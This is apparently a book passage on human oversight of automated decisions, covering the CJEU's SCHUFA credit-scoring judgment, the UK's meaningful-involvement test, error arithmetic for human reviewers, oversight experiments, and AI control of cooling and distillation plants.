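At Citigroup, a single trader entered the order, saw the warnings and dismissed them, so it was clear whose decision it was. In consumer lending, the employee who signs a refusal often works for a different company from the one that assessed the applicant. When a bank buys its credit scores from an agency, both companies can deny having made an automated decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled that the agency's score can itself be the decision.

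### Two companies, two denials

The activation chain starts at the credit agency. The best-known agency in Germany is SCHUFA, a private company that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. It assigns the person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group has. The bank receives the result as a score, and if the score falls below the bank's cut-off, an employee signs the refusal.

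The agency can say that it only supplies information and that the bank decides. The bank can say that an employee made the decision, not a machine. The employee might say that they applied the bank's cut-off to a score they could not check. All three statements can be true even though the applicant's refusal followed from a calculation.

These denials matter because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. There are three exceptions:

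- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. People subject to automated decisions are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

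The employee's signature matters legally because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person really made the decision, Article 22, the safeguards and the right to that information don't apply. A lender therefore has a reason to keep someone in the process even if that person never changes anything.

### What the Court decided

According to the CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also told her that its customers made the actual decisions.

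OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score is already an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The CJEU split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. On the second condition, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application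 "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient.

This reasoning changes what the employee's signature can do. Once the score counts as the decision, the place to look for a human is the agency, where nobody assesses the individual applicant. The signature at the bank no longer affects whether the decision was "solely" automated. It matters only as evidence of how far the score determined the outcome. (The judgment contains no account of how the lender handled OQ's application, or of whether an employee looked at it.)

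The judges supported this reading by pointing to a gap in protection that would otherwise arise. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe one if its refusal was automated, but it could not provide it, because a bank generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

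The same gap affects the employee. Without knowing which data went into a score or how much each item counted, they have little chance of telling a sound score from a mistaken one. Even with payslips and bank statements in front of them, they can't tell whether the score already reflects the same facts. Relevant information is therefore usually the weakest of the five conditions of real control in this chain, since the employee may well have enough time and can intervene simply by approving the loan.

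The CJEU held that such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, and that a company can break the prohibition even if no individual invokes it. It did not declare SCHUFA's business unlawful. The only national law that might provide an exception was section 31 of Germany's data protection act. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about that section because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that court to settle the point.

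### How strongly is "strongly"?

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, notes that the ruling depends on a factual finding about what banks do with low scores. Different facts could lead to a different answer. The CJEU set no percentage. It used the phrases "draws strongly", "almost all cases" and "a determining role", and a score could meet one of these descriptions without clearly meeting the others.

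The finding also concerns only low scores. A bank might refuse nearly everyone below its cut-off because of their score, but examine the income and debts of everyone above it before deciding whether to lend.

Because the test depends on how the recipient uses the score, the same score can have a different legal status at different banks. If one bank refuses 99 percent of applicants below the cut-off and another lends to a third of them after an interview, the score is probably a decision when the agency sends it to the first bank, but probably not when it sends it to the second. To know its own obligations, an agency has to find out how its customers use its scores.

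The ruling may apply well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that help prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*.

### An override rate of one percent

A bank might have 10,000 applicants a year who score below its cut-off. If an employee reviews every file and approves 100, the override rate is 1 percent. That looks like refusal "in almost all cases", but the bank might insist that the employee decides independently.

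The override rate depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of files that deserve a different outcome under the bank's own lending policy, for example because the agency has recorded a debt that the applicant has already paid. Let *d* be the share of those files that the employee corrects, and *f* the share of the remaining files that the employee changes without good reason. Then

*override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f.*

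Very different employees can produce the same rate:

| | Careful | Passive | Arbitrary |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Files that deserve a different outcome | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Of those, files the employee changes | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Other files the employee changes | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistakes expected in a sample of 500 refusals | 0 | 45 | 5 |

The careful employee finds every mistake in a good score, the passive one misses nine out of ten mistakes in a poor score, and the arbitrary one approves files more or less at random. A higher rate would not settle the matter either, because if a regulator demanded at least 5 percent, the bank could comply by approving another 400 files without reading them.

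The last row of the table shows how a bank could distinguish the careful employee from the passive one. A second reviewer checks a random sample of the refusals without seeing the score or the first employee's decision. To catch the arbitrary employee, the reviewer also has to examine the 100 approvals, 99 of which would have no good reason behind them. Repayment records help only with the approvals, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank could also plant files with known errors and count how many the employee catches.

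The records of individual cases should also show what the employee saw besides the score, when they opened the file, what they checked and why they agreed or disagreed, and that all of this happened before the bank informed the applicant. One employee handling 10,000 files over 220 eight-hour working days has about ten and a half minutes for each. If the log shows that files are typically open for 20 seconds, a written reason such as "score confirmed after full review" isn't credible.

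None of this directly measures how strongly the bank draws on the score, because an employee can agree with a score without relying on it. The bank could test this by giving employees copies of old files in which only the score differs. If they refuse a file when the score is low and approve the same file when it is high, the score determines their decision. If their decisions depend mostly on the rest of the file, the bank has good evidence that the score does not determine them, even if employees rarely override it.

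Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has treated a low override rate as a reason to ask for such evidence. Its early advice, described in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), was that companies should flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, since the law might class their decisions as solely automated. Reviewers also had to be confident that nobody would penalise them for disagreeing. Requiring both routine agreement and a lack of proof is sensible, because even the careful employee in the table agrees 99 percent of the time. Placing the burden of proof on the bank also fits the GDPR, which requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance.

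### Explaining the score

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good, so the refusal is hard to understand without knowing how the assessment worked. An Austrian court had already found that the agency had to give her meaningful information about the assessment's logic. The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the CJEU what the agency had to provide.

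The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires the agency to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. If the agency considers part of the information a trade secret, it must show that part to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law must not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

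This weakens the defence SCHUFA had used against OQ. The ruling's interpretation is final and binds national courts, although the Austrian court still has to apply it to the customer's case.

This kind of explanation would also help the person signing the refusal. If a bank employee knew that one unpaid invoice had pushed an applicant below the cut-off, they could ask whether the invoice was real. But the right belongs to the applicant, who normally has no reason to use it until after the refusal. A bank that wants its employees to use their judgement would have to get similar information from the agency in advance.

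### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions in Britain's post-Brexit version of the GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The act put the same wording into the rules for law enforcement, which the legislation page *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) records as fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under those rules, anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, of which credit scoring is an example.

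The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out what the reviewer needs. Its criteria overlap heavily with the five conditions of real control:

| Condition of real control | What the ICO expects of the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Time to decide | Involvement before the decision applies, while it can still change |
| Relevant information | Takes into account the data and factors behind the decision |
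| Competence | Has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks |
| Authority to refuse | Has discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| A means that works | Can influence the outcome |

The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every case, so spot checks are not enough. The company should also record what the reviewer did. The time criterion is the weakest, because the draft requires the review to come early enough but sets no minimum length for it.

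The draft would not let a bank argue that its managers made the human decision when they set the cut-off. It accepts a similar argument for very simple rules, such as a shop's choice of which payment cards to take, but not where a system evaluates personal information. It also doesn't count designing the system as human involvement, because that happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. Engineers would find this odd, since choosing the settings in advance was the only effective form of human control in the Iberian blackout. But Article 22 and its British counterpart protect individuals, and a well-chosen cut-off doesn't help an applicant whose record is wrong.

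The ICO also separates involvement from intervention. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* it defines intervention as a review that a person can request after a solely automated decision. In one example, a bank raises credit limits automatically and looks at a case only if the customer objects. The bank may do this, but it must treat the decisions as automated. British law now broadly allows such decisions if the company provides the safeguards, with tighter rules for sensitive data.

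Companies do not always classify their own systems correctly. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment software only supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that companies apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These findings aren't specific to lending, but a bank has the same incentive to call its score "decision support".

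The statutory test is law, but the guidance is not final. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's notice (2026), and the ICO plans to draw on the guidance for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The new text would make clear that a company can use an automated decision that meets the article's conditions even if a person could have made it. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban.

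The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, appear to have dropped the idea. The Council circulated a compromise text (2026) in February, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to the structure of Article 22 seemed to have been removed. The Council agreed its formal position on 21 October 2026, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). A summary by the Society for Computers & Law does not list Article 22 among the main changes to the GDPR.

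The proposal isn't dead, because the European Parliament has not yet taken a position. The Brussels Times reports that talks between the two will begin once it has. Until they agree on a new text, Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment stand as they are. (The EU AI Act imposes a separate duty of human oversight.)

### Are applicants better off with the score?

Lenders can reply that human discretion does not deserve this protection. A score treats two applicants with the same data the same way, whereas two employees may not, and the same employee may be stricter on some days than on others. Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. The ICO accepts part of this argument in *What is ADM?* (2026), where it describes automated decisions as more consistent and based on criteria that a company can audit and improve.

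Adding a person may even make decisions worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. Where the AI was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone. That result covers many kinds of task and does not prove anything about lending, but it is a reason to doubt that a human check can only help.

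The ICO also warns that scoring means judging individuals by what is typical of a group, and that out-of-date data can affect large numbers of people at once. Consistency does not solve either problem. A score that wrongly marks down everyone who has recently moved house is consistent, and every bank that buys it will repeat the mistake. An employee who can see the applicant's file may have information the model lacks, such as that the unpaid debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

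But even if the lenders' argument is right, it only supports automating the decision openly, not having an employee sign off on the score without exercising any judgement. That signature may still take the decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Wilson and colleagues object to this use of "human in the loop" because people may know very little about decisions that lack the protection of those rules because a human was supposedly involved.

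A lender that trusts its score more than its staff can tell applicants that the decision is automated, rely on one of the legal exceptions and explain the result. Its employees could then spend their time on the applicants who object. They could give each of these files an hour instead of ten and a half minutes, and the applicants can supply the facts that the score left out.

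## What experiments show about people who review machine output

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people and AI worked on a task together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. According to MIT Sloan, this was the researchers' most surprising finding. A lender who would rather automate a decision than add a reviewer can cite this result.

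On average, the combinations scored lower than the better party working alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

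Adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better on its own, as the lenders assume, but when people were better on their own, the combination beat both. The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI reduced performance in making decisions, but did significantly better in creating content. Approving a loan or a trade is a decision, so the result for decisions applies to most supervisors.

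This comparison is demanding because a combination can do worse than the AI alone and still beat the person alone. That matters to a bank whose only alternative is an unaided loan officer. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn of publication bias and differences between the experiments. But as AI improves, the machine alone will be better at more tasks, and a reviewer on those tasks has to contribute something specific to be worth including.

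### Trusting too much and too little

Early experiments studied people's tendency to trust machines too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its recommendations when these contradicted their training and instruments that were always right. On the monitoring task, they did worse than students without the aid. Later researchers described the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when following it would produce a better result. The same reviewer can make both mistakes on different files.

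### Loans and jobs with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment to look for both mistakes among professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* and give the detailed results in a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

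In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In a second task, each received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 units, and then chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict both results. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

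That summer, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair AI and 477 saw grades from the generic AI. Both AIs graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told the generic AI group that relying on its grades might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

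These professionals were in control by the counterfactual test, since their choice was final and they could see the reasons for each grade, but having control did not help them choose well.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Units repaid by the applicants bankers chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Units repaid if bankers had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
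| Sums solved by the applicants personnel staff chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved if personnel staff had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than random choice, and AI did not improve their performance. Following the generic AI every time would have raised bankers' repayments by about 9 percent and the number of sums by about 8 percent. These estimates may be too high, because the researchers trained the models on the same pool of applicants and did not test them on a separate one.

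Even when the AI's advice was strongest, with one applicant graded two grades above the other, the professionals chose the lower-graded applicant about 45 percent of the time. Someone who ignored the grades would have done so about half the time. These frequent overrides did not improve the results.

Participants were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The Commission's summaries of this finding differ in emphasis. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that they were just as likely to follow it whether or not the AI was fair. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who sees only the second could easily think that participants often followed the advice.

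The advice still somewhat influenced who got the loan or the job. Without AI, a woman was about 4 percentage points more likely to be selected than an otherwise similar man competing against her. German professionals were about 6 points less likely to choose an Italian than a similar German, while Italian professionals showed almost no preference. The generic AI, which graded men and Germans higher, led participants to choose fewer Italians. The fair AI removed the advantage for women but did not remove the German participants' bias against Italians.

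The two publications give different accounts of how the generic AI affected women's chances. According to the paper, the AI turned the bias in women's favour into a bias against them. In the longer report's detailed results, the bias in women's favour shrank overall and reversed only among male professionals.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with and without AI. Participants therefore did not use fair advice as a baseline for discriminating more precisely, a possibility the researchers had also considered.

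Participants had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite what the researchers had told them, and those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than other participants to have followed it. A bank would probably learn very little by surveying its reviewers about whether they exercise judgement.

The researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A lack of feedback could also explain the result. Participants made 12 choices in an unfamiliar task without seeing how any of them turned out, so they could not learn that the AI predicted better than they did.

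Follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers suggest that reviewers have less authority at work than they had in the experiment. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one finance professional said. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. The volunteers also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

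Many volunteers believed that they weighed an applicant's characteristics together while the AI merely added them up. The explanations they saw had encouraged this belief. These were produced with LIME, a method that approximates a complicated model with a simple set of weights, and were much cruder than the model itself.

### Operators in a simulated chemical plant

A control-room operator has to respond while the process is still changing, which makes the design of the screen more important. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of this in which 92 people, in four equal groups, operated a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The simulator had 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant by design.

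| Group | Alarm display | Procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No priorities | On paper | No |
| 2 | Colours for priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Colours for priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Colours for priority | On screen | Yes |

Each group differs from the next in one respect, so the researchers could separate the effects of alarm colours, on-screen procedures and AI.

Participants had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three faults. In the first, a pressure controller failed and the operator had to adjust a nitrogen valve manually. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the pump's power. In the third, a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water both failed. The operator had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while someone repaired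 the equipment on site. The researchers recorded response times, actions and eye movements, asked participants during each fault what they thought was happening, and gave them questionnaires on workload.

The group without alarm colours took longer to respond, opened more screens than necessary and acknowledged more alarms. Some of its members did not know which alarm was critical, so they followed the wrong procedure first and found the right one only after failing to fix the problem.

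The AI combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning, a method that improves a program's choices through trial and error. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) explains that the AI's suggestion box could give the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system can improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload. It also reports that operators may understand the situation less well as they come to depend on the system's guidance, a result Bainbridge would have expected.

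Many people in the AI group hardly used the suggestions. They preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they were short of time. If the AI's suggestions seemed to conflict with the procedures, they stopped using the AI. The comparison between groups therefore measures the effect of offering AI advice, which may differ from the effect of following it.

Newer formats were not always better. *Human Factors in Alarm Response Procedures* compared 46 people and found that those with paper procedures had slightly better situational awareness than those with on-screen ones, and that they preferred paper. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) found that participants with coloured alarms and paper procedures rated their procedures slightly higher than the other groups did.

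During the third fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none did, and they kept responding to other alarms as they sounded. This suggests that a plant cannot deal with an alarm flood just by telling operators what to ignore. One participant also pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. The researchers had already recoloured the shutdown button after an earlier mix-up.

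Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff, which limits how far the results apply to working operators. An operator with ten years at a plant may know which alarms are critical without colour coding, and may be slower to accept a computer's suggestion or better at spotting a wrong one. The students also faced no real consequences if the simulated reactor overheated. The finding on alarm priorities is the most likely to apply to working operators, since it agrees with investigators' findings from real accidents such as Milford Haven.

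The experiment's larger limitation for understanding oversight is that all three faults were in the plant's equipment, not in the AI's advice, so it did not measure how often an operator would have caught a bad suggestion.

### When review adds errors

Reviewers correct some of a machine's mistakes, but they also reverse some decisions that were right. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 percent of the mistakes, which is 60, and wrongly reverses 1 percent of the 9,800 right decisions, which is 98. The 140 remaining mistakes and 98 new ones add up to 238 errors, 19 percent more than without review. Errors increase here because right decisions are so much more common than wrong ones that reversing even 1 percent of them adds more errors than the reviewer removes.

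In the notation of the credit example, *e* is the machine's error rate, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the rate of wrong reversals. If each decision has two possible outcomes, review reduces errors only if

*e × d > (1 − e) × f.*

In the example, the reviewer corrects 0.6 percent of all decisions but wrongly reverses 0.98 percent. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 49 percent of the mistakes instead of 30, or wrongly reverse only about 0.6 percent of the correct decisions instead of 1 percent.

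Review reduces errors only if more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. Here, 60 out of 158 are. An organisation can therefore check whether review is reducing errors by auditing a sample of the overrides, even if it doesn't know how many mistakes the reviewer missed.

The same reviewer can be useful with a poor machine and harmful with a good one:

| Machine's mistakes in 10,000 decisions | Mistakes caught | Right decisions reversed | Errors after review |
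|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |
| 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| 50 | 15 | about 100 | about 135 |

This may partly explain the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. It also means that if an organisation improves its software without changing the review, a reviewer who used to improve decisions can start to make them worse.

Counting errors is only enough if they all cost the same. If a missed mistake costs *A* and a wrongly reversed decision costs *B*, review pays when

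*e × d × A > (1 − e) × f × B.*

In the first example, that means *A* must be more than about 1.6 times *B*. If a missed mistake costs €10,000 and a wrong reversal costs €1,000, the reviewer prevents €600,000 of losses and causes €98,000, so the review is worthwhile even though the number of errors rises. If the costs are swapped, the reviewer prevents €60,000 of losses and causes €980,000. The reviewer's time also costs money, and 10,000 reviews at five minutes each take more than 800 hours.

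For Enbridge's analysts, dismissing a real leak alarm could cost the company far more than correctly dismissing a false one saved. If each correct dismissal saved $50,000 (an invented figure), the $767 million cleanup would cancel out the savings from about 15,000 of them. At Enbridge's rate of leak alarms, the analysts would have to work for 5 to 13 years without a mistake to make that many.

### Remedies and their effects

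A remedy for automation bias has to help reviewers catch more of the machine's errors without leading them to overturn too many more correct decisions, and researchers often measure only the errors caught. One common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar techniques on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Taken together, the techniques reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest.

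Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried the same approach with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. That raises both *d* and *f*, so it helps when the machine makes many mistakes but may do harm when it makes few. The extra step did not lengthen the task, which removes a common objection.

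Reviewers may miss errors because errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find a target object in cluttered images. Participants missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Planting known errors among real cases makes errors less rare, but it may also make reviewers more suspicious of correct decisions.

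*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people ran a process-control simulation with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but the training did not completely remove the risk that they would follow a wrong diagnosis.

Planted errors also give a rough measure of the catch rate, as in the credit example. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between about 21 and 39 percent. This estimate and an audit of overrides give an organisation most of what it needs to decide whether the review is worth keeping. ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, argues that organisations should not rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse.

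The evidence that explanations help reviewers is weaker. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also had explanations, and they followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Explanations usually accompany both good and bad advice, so they help only reviewers who can use them to spot errors. Some reviewers can, and the same article mentions British child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

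Reducing the workload has the best support from the control-room experiments, in which alarm colours shortened response times. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar approach for office work. In its workshops, computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check the marks an AI had given to 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every mark, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make or concentrated on borderline marks. The workshops did not measure how many mistakes each approach caught.

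Reviewing only the decisions most likely to be wrong could reduce errors. Suppose software flags 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions as doubtful, and these contain half of the 200 mistakes. The same reviewer, with the same accuracy as before, would catch 30 of those 100 mistakes and wrongly reverse 9 of the 900 correct decisions. Total errors would fall from 200 to 179, whereas reviewing everything raised them to 238. The reviewer would also have ten times as long for each case, which might raise the catch rate. The other 9,000 decisions would still contain 100 mistakes, so someone would have to check a random sample of them to detect whether the software had started to miss more.

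## Machine learning that runs cooling plants and distillation columns

At some plants, staff no longer approve each of the software's decisions. They set limits in advance and decide when the software may run, and it chooses settings within those limits, often every few minutes. Google made this change to the cooling of its data centres in 2018, after operators found that carrying out the software's advice was too much work.

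### From advice to control at Google

Servers give off a lot of heat, which pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove. The most efficient settings for this equipment depend on the weather, the load and one another. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in 2016 that it had trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Other networks predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommended settings within operating limits.

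At this stage, data-centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The managers were a gate, in Baum and Laux's terms. DeepMind claimed that the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40 percent.

Gamble and Gao (2018) write in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling over more equipment. But implementing them took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work. The system that followed ran on a five-minute cycle, so anyone approving every cycle would have had to do so 288 times a day.

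In each cycle, software in Google's cloud read thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently or that broke limits set by the operators, and chose the most efficient of the rest. The data centre's own control system checked the instructions against a second set of limits before carrying them out.

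If the plant broke a safety limit anyway, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI mode at any time, and the conventional rules would take over. Stopping the AI did not stop the cooling, so it was a much easier decision than disconnecting Knight Capital's router.

Google claimed average energy savings of about 30 percent after nine months, up from 12 percent at the start. This is less than the 40 percent reported in 2016, although the two figures use different measures. Google had deliberately kept the software within a narrow operating range, which reduced the energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Widening it would be a safety decision. At Citigroup, staff loosened a control because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for two years.

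Gamble and Gao do not report how often operators left AI mode or how often the automatic fallback took over. Those figures would have shown how much supervision the system still needed.

### Limits that depend on a prediction

A later trial shows in more detail what setting limits involves. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a similar algorithm on the cooling of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). DeepMind and Google ran the trial with Trane, which supplies building controls.

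The software had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. It could always obey a limit on an action, such as the lowest temperature it may request from a chiller, by never requesting less. A limit on a reading is harder to obey because the reading lies in the future. The software therefore used several neural networks to predict it, and kept an action only if

*μ + α × σ ≤ u,*

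where *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* measures how much the networks disagree, *α* sets the degree of caution and *u* is the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 10°C, and the networks predict 9.4°C on average with a spread of 0.4. With *α* = 1 the total is 9.8 and the software may take the action, but with *α* = 2 it is 10.2 and the software rejects it. This protects against predictions that the networks disagree on, but not against a mistake they all make.

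Building managers could easily look at a situation and tell whether something was wrong, but they found it very difficult to list every such situation in advance, precisely enough for software to use. Some combinations of limits left the software with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The researchers and Trane had to revise the limits during the trial. Most managers have never practised setting limits, although they already have the skill needed to approve actions.

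Managers also need help judging whether the software is fit to run, because a model can predict past data well and still be useless for choosing settings. Some of the early models made accurate predictions without using the settings, because the conventional controller had rarely changed them. The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the model's response with what engineers expected.

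### A column that operators ran by hand

Google's software replaced working conventional automation, whereas at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, similar technology took over a job that operators had been doing manually. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials and makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, in a distillation column that separates it from substances with similar boiling points. The column's liquid level has to stay steady to protect product quality, and the column should use as much waste heat and as little steam as possible.

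Two valves were the difficulty. The plant's staff had tried to automate them with ordinary feedback control and with more advanced software, but neither coped with changes in the weather and other disturbances. Operators therefore adjusted the valves themselves and often had to step in. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, replaced this work with reinforcement learning in three steps:

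1. The algorithm learned by trial and error on a simulator of the plant.
2. Engineers refined the result, and operators typed the valve settings it proposed into the control system.
3. The software set the valves directly.

In the second step, people had to approve the system's proposals, as Google's managers did in 2016, but only during a limited test. This is a sensible use of approval, because operators' skills are still fresh enough for them to compare each proposal with what they would have done themselves.

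Direct control began with a trial from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the system needed 40 percent less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level, and that no problems occurred although the outside temperature varied by about 40°C over the year.

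The company also claims that the same AI model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a shutdown. In its longer account, it says a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first trial. The claims are hard to reconcile unless these were two different shutdowns. The difference matters because anyone supervising such a system has to know whether to test the model again after every change to the plant.

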